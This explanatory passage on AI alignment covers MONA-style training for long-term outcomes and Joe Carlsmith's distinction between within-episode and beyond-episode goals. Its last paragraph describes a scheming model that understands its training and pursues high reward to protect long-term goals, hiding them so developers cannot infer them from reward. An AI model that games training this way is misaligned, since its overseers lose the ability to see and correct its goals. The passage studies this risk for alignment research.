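MONA suggests a way to train for long-term results without waiting for them. An overseer could spend weeks on a forecast, or use a prediction market, and reward an action for its expected effect ten years later. The agent would then learn only as much foresight as the overseer has. It would have no incentive to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant.

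A model may have multi-step strategies even if its training gives it no incentive to use them. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs although pretraining rewards them for one token at a time, and that a model with a strong "character" could pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Long-term behaviour can therefore come from transfer or knowledge even if training never credits an early action for a later reward.

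### Goals beyond the episode

An agent may pursue a long strategy within an episode without caring what happens after it. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes within-episode goals from *beyond-episode goals*, which concern results after the episode ends. If an agent runs a business for a simulated year and wants the highest balance at the end, it has a within-episode goal, even if its plan takes most of the year to pay off. It has a beyond-episode goal if it wants the business to thrive for decades.

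Carlsmith defines the episode by what training rewards, which may differ from what developers call an episode. Suppose developers treat each conversation as an episode but reward a chatbot when the user comes back the next day. Training then favours behaviour in one conversation that affects the next, so by Carlsmith's definition the episode covers both.

Events after an episode ends can't change its reward, so training never directly favours an agent for causing them. But training doesn't necessarily remove a goal that concerns those later events. An agent that wants profit this year and one that wants profit for decades may act identically during a one-year episode. Training affects them differently only if the second agent gives up reward within the year for a later gain, such as by making an investment that pays off in year three. The lower reward then makes that behaviour less likely.

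Carlsmith describes two ways a model might come to have goals that extend beyond the training episode. It might develop goals without a time limit, since an interest in scientific progress, for example, doesn't naturally stop at the end of an episode. Or training might favour a model with long-term goals because it understands the training process and seeks a high reward to protect those goals. A model of the second kind would avoid investments that lowered its reward during training, so developers couldn't infer its goals from its reward.
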